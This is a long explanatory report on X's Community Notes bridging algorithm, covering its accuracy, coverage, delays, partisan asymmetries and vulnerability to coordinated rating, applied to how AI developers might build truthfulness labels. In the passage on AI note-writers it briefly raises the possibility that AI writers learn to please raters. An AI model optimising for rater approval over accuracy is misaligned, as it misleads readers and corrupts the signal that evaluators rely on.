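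X also runs the same formula on different parts of the data. A Core model handles countries where Community Notes is well established, an Expansion model handles countries where it is newer, and Topic models use only ratings on particular subjects. According to a March 2025 version of the guide, X holds every note back for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. In November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a trial of a new way of combining scores, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions.

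These additions make the system harder to explain. A rater whose note just missed the threshold could check the arithmetic in the example by hand, but would need programming skills and a lot of data to check the full system.

### Whether bridging did better than majority rule

Twitter compared the rules before switching. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users about potentially misleading posts. People who saw a post with a note chosen by the new type of model were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw the post alone. For notes that met the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans rated the model's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Democrats rated them about 3 points higher.

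Those figures probably overstate the model's advantage somewhat. Twitter used that survey to choose among eight ways of ranking notes, so the chosen model may have done well partly by luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, notes with high scores from that model reduced agreement by 26%. That survey didn't include notes selected by the old rule, so it can't show how much of the advantage remained. All eight researchers worked at Twitter.

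The April survey also shows that agreement among raters doesn't guarantee equal approval from the public. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, a gap of about 30 points. That may still be much better than a partisan label would do.

Changing the rule might also affect how people rate. Twitter switched to the new model on February 28, 2022, and used a banner to tell contributors that majority rule no longer decided which notes appeared. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after. They fitted the formula separately to each period, using 8,805 English-language notes in total.

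Before the switch, raters' viewpoint factors formed two distinct clusters. Afterward the clusters were less distinct, and the notes' viewpoint factors changed in the same way. Raters' leniency and notes' helpfulness scores did not change significantly.

Bertani and colleagues then looked for the same pattern without using the formula. They drew a network in which a link from one contributor to another was positive or negative, depending on how the first had rated the second's notes. They searched for the split into two camps with the fewest exceptions, meaning negative links inside a camp or positive links between camps. Before the switch, the best split had 74% fewer exceptions than it would have had with the positive and negative links shuffled at random. After the switch, it had 65% fewer. Contributors had also become more critical of one another, with negative links rising from 32% to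 39% of the total, but their criticism followed the two camps less closely.

The paper's title says the algorithm decreased polarization, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. No comparison group kept the old rule, and other things changed at the same time. The number of people rating notes doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, while the share who passed the system's filters fell from 36% to 17%. The pattern held among contributors active in both periods, so turnover can't be the whole explanation. But the news changed too, and the posts rated in the later months may have been less divisive. Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause.

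The study also does not show that the new rule chose better notes. Independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The researchers also drew these notes at random from all those contributors had written, whether or not the system had labeled them helpful. The test therefore compares the writing in the two periods more than the rules for selecting notes.

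The study raises the possibility that raters may judge claims less as partisans if they know that support from one side won't be enough, though some may instead learn to rate strategically. A developer could test this by explaining the rule to half of the raters and comparing the two halves' accuracy on gold questions.

### What the viewpoint factor measures

X doesn't give the model anyone's party, age or opinions. The model derives the factor entirely from which people rated which notes the same way. Meta, which has introduced a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also relies only on rating history. In Meta's example, Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes about football helpful, and Maria rates all five not helpful. The system infers that Maria probably has a different view of football. If all three later rate the same note helpful, Maria's agreement with the other two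 is the informative part.

The factor follows whatever division best predicts the ratings, and that division need not be political, as in the example. In Community Notes, it appears to be mainly between left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes about immigration, elections and climate divided raters strongly along the main line, while notes about scams did not. They also cite a study of 13 countries in which the platform's factor corresponded to a separate measure of left and right. But a single factor can miss a second line of division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Bertani and colleagues caution that the factor describes how people rate and doesn't directly measure ideology.

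A factor's sign is arbitrary, so −1 could mean left in one fit and right in the next. A factor near zero could belong to a political moderate, to someone whose disagreements follow some other pattern, or to someone with too few ratings to place. The factors also depend on who is in the rater pool. If a developer recruited only progressives and moderate Democrats, the model would find the main disagreement between them and give high scores to notes that both sides rated well, even if no conservative had approved any of those notes.

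Still, an inferred factor doesn't depend on people describing their politics honestly. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses a note's factor to measure how polarized the note's ratings are. A developer can use the same number to find claims whose wording or evidence needs another look.

### Asking about truth instead of helpfulness

A high Community Notes score means that a note has broad appeal after the model adjusts for viewpoint and leniency, not that the note is true. The evaluation by Bertani and colleagues used the platform's own list of reasons for ratings. People who found a note helpful could say that it cited high-quality sources, was easy to understand, addressed the post's claim, gave important context or used neutral language. None of those reasons is simply that the note is correct. People who found a note unhelpful could choose "incorrect information,"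 but they could also cite typos or say that the post didn't need a note.

A true note can therefore score badly. Wojcik and colleagues give the example of a well-sourced note that people reject because they find it combative or hard to read. They also warn that large groups may approve a misleading note because it fits what they already believe.

X does give some weight to accuracy. According to the 2025 guide, the system looks for notes that raters mark as "incorrect" even though the model predicted that those raters would not. It holds these notes to a higher threshold and can block them entirely. This catches some errors, but it depends on raters noticing them.

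A developer who wants truthfulness labels should ask raters directly whether one specific claim is true. Wojcik and colleagues found that, among people who saw a post without a note, rating the post as "accurate" had a correlation of only 0.45 with agreeing with its main claim. They suspect that some people call a post accurate because it expresses what they see as a larger truth, even if its specific claim is wrong.

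Changing the question also requires changing the model, because a single scale from 0 to 1 can't represent both "partly true" and "unsettled." A simple solution is to fit the model separately for each label. To get a score for "true," the developer counts every "true" label as 1 and every other label as 0, then does the same for "false," "partly true" and "unsettled." If none of the four scores is high enough, the developer records a disagreement instead of an agreed label.

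The developer also can't assume that 0.40 is the right threshold. In the example, μ was 0.20, so a note needed an average approval of 60%. If μ were 0.35, it would need 75%. The developer should use one set of gold questions to find the score above which labels are nearly always correct, then check that threshold with another set.

Even with a better question, the score still measures agreement. If 95% of the left and 20% of the right say that a claim is true, the formula gives it the same 0.375 as note A and withholds the label, whether the left is correct or badly mistaken. The formula would also easily pass a falsehood that both sides believe.

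### When to use the simpler rule

The Community Notes model solves a problem for X, which has over a million raters who choose which notes to rate and whose politics it doesn't ask about. Many AI developers don't have this problem. A developer who recruits a panel can ask for each rater's party and ideology and have both sides judge every claim, and the lower-side rule is then usually the better choice.

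The 60% rule is easier to explain. A member of Congress or a skeptical user can understand and check the sentence "At least 60% of the liberals and 60% of the conservatives called this claim true." The rule also protects each side, because high approval from one cannot make up for the other's rejection. Maximum equal approval, a standard for judging a finished model's answers, is similarly meant to protect the less satisfied side. If the developer instead fixed the raters' positions in the Community Notes formula at −1 and +1, the formula would do little more than average the two percentages, and a claim with the ratings of note C would pass.

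The lower-side rule needs enough raters. Suppose that 65% of liberals and 65% of conservatives would call a claim true if a developer could ask all of them. With 12 raters from each side, the lower of the two rates will average only about 57%, because chance usually pushes at least one side below 65% and the rule counts the lower side. Even if the developer requires only half of the raters on each side to call the claim true, it will fail about 16% of the time. More raters reduce this problem. The developer could also start with 12 on each side and recruit more only for claims near the threshold.

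Differences in strictness can also distort the rule. If conservative raters are more reluctant than liberal ones to call anything true, their rate of "true" answers will usually be the lower one, even on claims that don't divide people politically. The rater intercept in the Community Notes model adjusts for some of this. With the simpler rule, the developer can compare how often each side answers "true" on gold questions and give both sides clearer instructions if the rates differ.

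The sample panel in the previous section also had six raters who fit neither group. The developer could treat them as a third side, but six people are too few for a reliable veto, since one person's rating changes the group's approval rate by almost 17 percentage points. Reporting their labels separately is safer unless the developer can recruit more of them. A country with several large parties would raise the same problem, because each added group needs enough raters and can also reject the claim.

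The Community Notes model makes more sense when raters choose their own claims, when each claim has only a few ratings, or when the developer can't collect political information. It can also supplement the simpler lower-side rule. If liberals and conservatives each split six to six on a claim, that rule gives 50% but doesn't show why the raters disagree. Fitting the model to the panel's labels on many claims could show that the same people keep siding together for some reason other than party. The developer could then ask those raters what they disagree about and recruit the next panel with that division in mind.

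## What requiring agreement costs in accuracy and coverage

Requiring agreement from both sides has three drawbacks. Raters on both sides may accept a wrong label, they may fail to agree on a correct one, leaving the claim unlabeled, and reaching agreement takes time. Most of the evidence on these drawbacks comes from Community Notes, and some of it doesn't apply to a paid panel.

### Wrong labels that both sides accept

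The most careful check of accuracy is a 2024 study of vaccine notes, published in the medical journal JAMA. John Ayers and colleagues found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccination from December 2022 to December 2023, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged a random sample of 205. They found 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. The other 2% were partly accurate, meaning that they addressed conclusions scientists still debate.

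The 0.5% error rate represents one note out of 205. With a sample this small, the true rate could be nearly 3%, which would still be low. The sources were mostly good, and only 7% of the notes relied on sources such as blogs or tabloids.

This is good evidence about vaccine notes, but a developer shouldn't assume the same accuracy on other subjects. One of the researchers said that the notes typically corrected obvious misinformation, and 37% of them dealt with conspiracy theories. Claims about the effect of immigration on wages are rarely so obviously true or false. The accuracy figure also applies only to notes that reached readers. If X lowered its threshold to display more notes, the additional ones might be less accurate.

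Agreement between the two sides doesn't screen out unreliable sources either. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, studied a year of notes for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. Of the 50 notes with the most "helpful" ratings, 64% cited a broad range of reliable references. But across all the notes that raters had marked helpful, there were dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated outlets such as RT and Sputnik. A note that links to RT may still be true, and its writer may only want to show where a rumor started. There appears to be no study of displayed notes on strongly partisan subjects that is as careful as the vaccine study.

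### Correct labels that never win agreement

Most notes never reach readers. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) analyzed the 1.9 million notes that X had released by March 2025. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, X displayed 11.97%. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85.22% stayed undecided. Estimates vary somewhat with the period and with which notes researchers count. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85% of the notes in their June 2026 data. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, Meta said in September 2025 that it had published 6% of the notes on its own platforms, but it doesn't release the data needed to check this.

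Some of the roughly nine in ten notes that X doesn't display are wrong, unnecessary or about matters of opinion, and many others receive too few ratings. X published 7.76% of notes written in Greek, for instance, but Greek notes get about half as many ratings as the typical note. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for that, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, close to the global rate. A developer who pays 30 people to judge every claim won't have this shortage, so X's low display rate overstates what a paid panel would lose.

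The share of accurate, heavily rated notes that go unpublished is a better measure of lost coverage. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X published only two. The posts left without a note included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, reported in 2024 that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. In both cases the organization's own analysts decided which notes were accurate, and the first sample is small. Still, the results suggest that bridging keeps most accurate notes about elections from being published.

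Requiring agreement benefits prominent politicians on both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among posts that attracted proposed notes, less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign and 3% of those by Elon Musk had a note displayed. In the published version of their paper, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026), they argue that the system leaves the most divisive content without notes by design. X could display more notes by lowering its threshold or changing the penalties in its formula.

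More coverage might lose X some of the trust that bridging was meant to earn. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that people trust the notes partly because the notes seldom address the most divisive subjects, and that this trust could fall if more of them did. They present no test of this. If they are right, surveys showing that both parties like Community Notes are weak evidence of how people would receive a process that labeled every contested claim.

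X may be able to gain some coverage without lowering its agreement threshold. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of them, more than double the rate for notes by people, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). Better wording may have helped, but the AI writers may also have picked easier posts. A higher display rate isn't evidence of higher accuracy, because AI writers may learn to please raters.

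### Which subjects bridge easily

*Two Fault Lines*, the September 2026 paper by Andreou and Sirivianos, has the most recent breakdown by subject. After fitting the Community Notes formula to the public ratings, they searched the 2.33 million notes for keywords to sort them into ten subjects. They also calculated what they call bridgeability:

bridgeability = share of notes published / (average distance of the notes' viewpoint factors from zero + 0.01)

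For scams, this is 0.272 / (0.267 + 0.01), or 0.98. For immigration it is 0.067 / (0.530 + 0.01), or 0.12.

| Subject | Notes published | Average distance from zero | Bridgeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.267 | 0.98 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.253 | 0.85 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.284 | 0.74 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.307 | 0.40 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.431 | 0.26 |
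| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.438 | 0.20 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.483 | 0.18 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.495 | 0.15 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.403 | 0.15 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.530 | 0.12 |

The publication rate is more useful to a developer than bridgeability, which in effect counts division twice because X already publishes fewer of the notes that divide raters. The keywords are also crude, since they cover only 21% of the notes, mostly English ones, and the list for scams includes "fake" and "hoax." But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much the same pattern in the United States with their own keywords and older data. In their data, X displayed 39.0% of notes about scams and impersonation, 6.0% of those about presidential candidates and parties, and 5.5% of those about Israel and Palestine.

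Divisions other than left and right also keep notes from readers. Andreou and Sirivianos gave each rater and note a second viewpoint factor and tested whether it helped predict ratings they had held back. With no viewpoint factor, the typical error was 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1. One factor reduced it to 0.309 and two reduced it to 0.290, but a third made almost no difference. The second factor gave no improvement when they scrambled the ratings at random, so it seems to capture a real pattern in the ratings.

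The researchers then left out notes about COVID and Ukraine and estimated raters' positions from the other subjects. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated the excluded notes, so a person's place on the second line reflects more than their opinion about one subject. The researchers interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and major news outlets, because COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. But they did not measure trust directly, and they say some of the pattern may reflect region or language.

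This second division is associated with a large difference in which notes readers see. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second line and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the furthest notes may simply be worse, since their helpfulness scores were also low.

The finding suggests one reason a panel might split evenly within each party. Half of the liberals and half of the conservatives may trust the agency that published a figure, while the rest don't. Asking raters about their trust in institutions when they join would show whether this is happening. Also requiring agreement between raters who trust the agency and raters who don't would leave even more claims unlabeled, so a developer should probably just record the division.

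### How long agreement takes

A note usually appears after most people have seen the post. De la Fuente and colleagues matched notes to English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025 and found a median delay of 15.6 hours between a post and its displayed note. They cite an earlier study that found a delay of 14.3 hours for December 2022 through 2023.

The need for agreement seems to cause less than half of this delay. Among notes approved in early 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the median time to approval was 15 hours and 17 minutes from the post, but only 4 hours and 47 minutes from the note's submission. Subtracting the medians suggests that, very roughly, two-thirds of the wait passes before the note is submitted.

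Crises are harder to cover. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in the fall of 2024. Only 10% of the posts ever had a displayed note, and the median delay, based on about five notes, was 46 hours. About half of the other posts had a proposed note that didn't win enough approval. They also examined 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% had a displayed note, but fewer than 15% of the rest had a proposed one. The main problem in that case was that nobody had written a note, so a more lenient approval rule would hardly have helped.

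A fifteen-hour delay matters little for labels that a developer will use for training months later, but it matters more for a chatbot that looks up labels while answering questions about the day's news. X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks, so a note that is still undecided then can stay undecided, but a developer can return to an undecided claim when better evidence appears.

### How far the crowd relies on fact-checkers

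Community Notes writers use the work of professional fact-checkers, although the program is often presented as an alternative to them. In *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) found that 3.2% of 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 linked to an organization certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links to fact-checkers in 3.5% of a larger set of notes. Stewart and colleagues also cite Borenstein and colleagues, who found such links in at least 5% of English notes and 7% of those that raters found helpful.

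News outlets are a much more common source, appearing in at least 25.9% of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied. But counting links underestimates how much note writers rely on fact-checkers, because a writer may learn from a fact-check that a photograph is old and then link only to the original photograph.

In Stewart and colleagues' data, raters found 12.7% of notes that cite fact-checkers helpful, compared with 8.1% of other notes. Notes citing fact-checkers also appeared about 90 minutes sooner on average, according to research by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita that de la Fuente and colleagues cite. The citation may not be the reason, because fact-checkers tend to cover claims that are easy to disprove, and raters may agree on those claims anyway. In Italian, where notes cite fact-checkers unusually often, those notes did slightly worse than average.

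Among American notes that cited fact-checkers, 26.9% of those by right-leaning writers reached readers, compared with 17.6% of those by left-leaning writers. This is surprising because many Republicans distrust fact-checkers. A possible explanation is that right-leaning writers mostly correct left-leaning posts. Raters on the right may like seeing such posts corrected, while raters on the left may trust the fact-checkers cited. If so, a developer could look for evidence that supports one side's position but comes from a source the other side trusts.

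A crowd can therefore lose some of its evidence if professional fact-checking shrinks. After Meta announced the end of its American partnership, 30% of fact-checking organizations expected to publish less and 8% thought they might close, according to a survey that Stewart and colleagues cite. A developer who replaces fact-checkers with a crowd should budget for the research that the crowd has been getting for free.

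### Comparing two processes on 1,000 claims

Requiring agreement can make labels more accurate but leave more claims unlabeled. Suppose a developer has 1,000 claims, 400 partisan and 600 neutral. A panel labels all of them and gets 90% right. A bridging rule labels only the 480 claims on which the two sides agree, 420 neutral and 60 partisan, and gets 97% of those right.

| | Panel | Bridging |
|---|---|---|
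| Claims labeled | 1,000 | 480 |
| Right | 900 | About 466 |
| Wrong | 100 | About 14 |
| Unlabeled | 0 | 520 |
| Partisan claims labeled | 400 of 400 | 60 of 400 |

Compared with bridging, the panel produces about 434 more correct labels and 86 more wrong ones. The panel is therefore the better choice unless one wrong label does more harm than about five correct ones do good. How that harm and benefit compare depends on how the developer uses the labels.

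Bridging is better when the developer will show labels to users as corrections, because a public mistake on a political claim can do lasting damage, while a missing correction usually goes unnoticed. Bridging also gives a more accurate general test of truthfulness. Because some labels are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would appear to make mistakes on 10% of the panel's claims but on only 3% of the bridged ones. Fewer labeling errors make it easier to tell two good models apart.

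The panel is better for testing how a model handles politics. The bridging rule leaves out 340 of the 400 partisan claims, and the 60 it keeps are probably the easiest. A model could do well on those and still be unreliable on the questions that draw complaints. For training, the panel's labels also cover far more of what people argue about. Two in five of them concern partisan claims, compared with one in eight of the bridged labels.

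But the panel's average accuracy doesn't show which kinds of claims it gets wrong. If the panel is right on 95% of the neutral claims and 82.5% of the partisan ones, its overall accuracy is still 90%, but 70 of the 100 wrong labels concern partisan claims. If most of those 70 errors favor the same party, training on them would give the model a political slant. A developer should therefore use gold questions to check whether the panel's errors favor one party before choosing it for training.

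The same ratings can be combined under either rule, so it makes sense for the developer to store both results for each claim and choose between them later, depending on the purpose.

If a claim goes unlabeled because raters disagreed, a model may learn to treat the evidence as unsettled. It may then present whether the 2020 election was stolen as an open question, which critics call false balance. Leaving some claims unlabeled can also mislead people directly. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

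### When one side makes more false claims

The hardest objection to seeking both sides' approval is that one party's supporters may make more false claims than the other's. If so, a process that applies the same standard to every claim will label more of their claims false. Those supporters may then see the process as biased, and the developer can equalize the number of false labels only by treating the sides differently.

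There is considerable evidence of such a difference among Americans on social media. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

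To learn whether the groups had also behaved differently before the suspensions, the researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, then counted how often each user had linked to sites with low ratings. Because conservatives might reject the fact-checkers' judgment, they also collected ratings from a politically balanced group of 970 ordinary people. By the balanced group's ratings, the median Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. The Trump group still shared far more such links when the researchers used only Republicans' ratings.

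Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead of news sites. They studied posts that attracted English-language notes between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's politics mainly from the accounts they followed. About 60% of the 218,382 proposed notes were on posts by Republicans. Raters found 10.41% of those notes helpful, compared with 6.78% of the notes on posts by Democrats. As a result, Republicans had written about 70% of the posts with helpful notes, 2.3 times as many as Democrats.

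Renault and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the imbalance. The first was that Republicans might post more, but in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats had written the larger share. The second was that Democrats might dominate Community Notes and target Republicans. In that case, the bridging formula should have made the imbalance smaller among helpful notes than among proposed ones, but it was larger. This second argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because it assumes that the formula gives the two sides roughly equal influence, which it may not do when one side has more raters.

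### Replies to the evidence

Many conservatives would object that "misinformation" is a subjective category that can hide bias against their opinions. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* raises this objection and concludes that the balanced ratings largely answer it. The balanced group trusted the New York Post and the Daily Mail, for instance, as well as The New York Times. But these raters judged whole websites rather than individual claims, and people may distrust a small site because they have never heard of it. Renault's study avoids this weakness because its raters judged notes on particular posts.

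Reason also points out that the period studied matters. Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share false claims about a stolen election in 2020. Reason suggests that Democrats were more likely to share dubious explanations of Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016, but it gives no figures for that. Mosleh and colleagues found a similar conservative lean in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, so the 2020 election can't be the whole explanation. They accept that the pattern could change in other periods.

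Deleted posts may exaggerate the difference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap between left-leaning and right-leaning users, but they could study only posts still online. They warn that people on the left may be quicker to delete a post once it has a note. The same problem could affect Renault's count, though probably not enough to reverse it. If both parties had written the same number of posts that received helpful notes, and Republicans had deleted none, Democrats would have had to delete about 57% of theirs to produce the recorded gap.

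A more serious doubt is that the conservatives who volunteer for Community Notes may trust institutions more than most Republicans do. If so, agreement between left and right within the program could still go against what many Republicans outside it believe. In Renault's data, the partisan imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans made 81.9% of the posts that had helpful notes. COVID is also where trust in institutions seems to divide raters most. Nobody appears to have tested whether the makeup of the volunteers explains the imbalance.

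None of these studies shows that the average Republican is more often wrong than the average Democrat. People who post about politics are unusual, and a few of them attract much of the attention. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 1,000 accounts wrote the posts that drew 35.8% of all proposed notes. The difference between left and right also varies by country. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found that conservative politicians in Germany and the United Kingdom linked to only slightly less reliable sources than their rivals on the left, a much smaller gap than in the United States.

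The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a neutral policy against false claims on American social media would probably have penalized conservatives more in these years. David Rand, one of the researchers behind both studies, made this point to MIT Sloan. Unequal totals therefore don't show whether a policy was biased or neutral, and the 2024 study doesn't rule out that Twitter was also biased.

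### Equal treatment without equal totals

Suppose a panel correctly labels 400 claims false, 280 from Party A and 120 from Party B. A developer who wants to look balanced could set an equal quota and keep 120 from each party. That would discard 160 correct labels, all for claims by Party A. The parties would also falsely appear to be wrong equally often.

A developer can use the same proportions of true and false claims from each side, as suggested earlier for training sets, without discarding any correct labels. If 40% of Party B's claims in the set are false, the developer can keep all 280 of Party A's false claims and add 420 of its true ones, so that 40% of Party A's claims are false too. The developer then has the extra work of finding and labeling those true claims.

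Bridging can affect the parties unequally even though it imposes no quota. If raters agree on 15% of each party's false claims, the developer gets labels for 42 of Party A's 280 false claims and 18 of Party B's 120. The parties are treated the same, but 238 of Party A's false claims remain unlabeled, compared with 102 of Party B's. Suppose instead that Party A's supporters are more protective of their own side, so that raters agree on only 10% of its false claims but 20% of Party B's. The totals of 28 and 24 then look fair, but they are close only because Party A's supporters blocked a larger share of correct labels.

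A developer should compare the process's error rates for each party on gold questions, not the total number of each party's claims it labels false. If the error rates are similar, a difference in those totals is not a reason to change the process. If the process rejects Party A's true claims more often than the other party's, Party A's supporters have a legitimate complaint, whatever the totals are.

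The developer can also use Mosleh and colleagues' check, recalculating the results with only Party A's raters. If those raters also label more of their own party's claims false, hostile raters are much harder to blame. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because they may be correcting a bias or defending their side.

Even a process that passes both checks may not persuade Party A's supporters, since people's view of a process depends heavily on whether they like its decisions. The developer can at least commit to the rule before seeing any results and publish the error rates for both parties. That gives skeptical members of Party A something to check, which a quota would not.

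## Protecting the ratings from manipulation and capture

When a note appears under a politician's post, readers can infer that people who usually disagree approved it. That approval is valuable, so people have a reason to fake or block it. Training labels may be even more valuable because they can affect a model's answers to millions of users. The more the public trusts a labeling process, the more a campaign, company or government can gain by steering it.

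Blocking a correct label is usually easier than getting a false one accepted, because a rule that requires agreement lets either side veto a label. On the sample panel of 12 liberals and 12 conservatives, where a label needs 60% support from each side, any five conservatives could block it.

Volunteer platforms are especially exposed to manipulation. An X user can become a rater with a six-month-old account, a verified phone number and no recent violations, and can then choose which notes to rate. A developer with a paid panel decides who joins and which claims they see, so an organized group can't send all its members to one claim. But each dishonest rater has more influence on a small panel, and because paid raters depend on the developer for income, the developer may be a bigger threat than outsiders.

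### Coordinated rating

Indicator, a news site, identified five X accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to hide corrective notes on 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives. The accounts voted against 97% of those notes, and an unusually large share of the notes that had been visible disappeared. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the accounts, and it acknowledged that some of their objections were correct.

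CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note on one of its posts. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. These findings don't prove that organized votes decided the outcome, since many notes lose their status without any known campaign.

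In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite threat, that a group might fake agreement across viewpoints to get a poor note displayed. Using recent notes from X's public data, they calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one over the 0.40 threshold. They did not manipulate any notes on X.

| Note's starting score | Share that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold |
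|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

*The higher figures assume that the coordinated accounts can imitate a wider range of viewpoints.*

The worst notes were therefore safe, while notes closer to the threshold were much more vulnerable. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, which can't happen under the lower-side rule.

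These figures apply to the core formula alone. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. It added another defense, based on sampling raters, before the researchers published. A poor note that reaches readers also attracts new ratings, which may remove it. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but have an interest in its reputation.

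Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12% of the raters, without coordinating, consistently voted against notes they considered helpful, every note the system displayed was unhelpful. When bad raters targeted notes with a particular slant, 5% to 20% of the pool was enough to suppress those notes.

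Real raters may behave differently, so the 12% figure isn't a reliable tipping point for X. But the simulation exposes a weakness in how X filters out raters who often disagree with the result. Once there were enough bad raters to change the result, the filter no longer caught them, a problem gold questions don't have.

### Disappearing notes and very active raters

Displayed notes often disappear even when nobody has found a campaign against them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that X first displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, and from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

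The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared, compared with 17.3% for notes that lasted. Raters who had usually agreed with the note's writer became more favorable after it appeared, while those who had usually disagreed became less favorable. The opposed raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in that period, but when the researchers reran X's algorithm without them, helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

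The researchers conclude that polarized or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. The rerun shows that opposed raters mattered, but leaving out a note's harshest critics would raise almost any note's score, whether or not their criticism was fair. The researchers also can't distinguish individual bias from coordination. X's waiting period for new notes may have changed the rate of disappearances since then.

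If people can still vote after seeing a provisional label, those most upset by it will have the strongest reason to return and vote against it. A developer can avoid much of this problem by collecting all the ratings before showing anyone the label. If new evidence appears later, a fresh panel can judge the claim again.

A few very active raters can also have a large influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people through December 2, 2025. About 20% of the raters supplied 80% of the ratings. The researchers estimated each rater's politics from whether the rater approved or rejected notes criticizing posts by Republicans and Democrats. The most active tenth of raters was more polarized than the rest and leaned more toward defending Republicans.

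Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. Removing ten people made 4,587 (3%) of the 152,565 displayed notes disappear. Removing 10,000, still under 1% of all raters, changed many more.

This is strong evidence that the system depends on a few people, but not that they manipulate it. Removing them also removes many ratings, so some notes may have disappeared because too few ratings remained. A better test would compare this result with the result of removing the same number of ratings at random. Note writing is also concentrated. In 2024, the top 1% of writers produced almost a third of the notes that raters found helpful, according to Indicator.

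### Defenses and their costs

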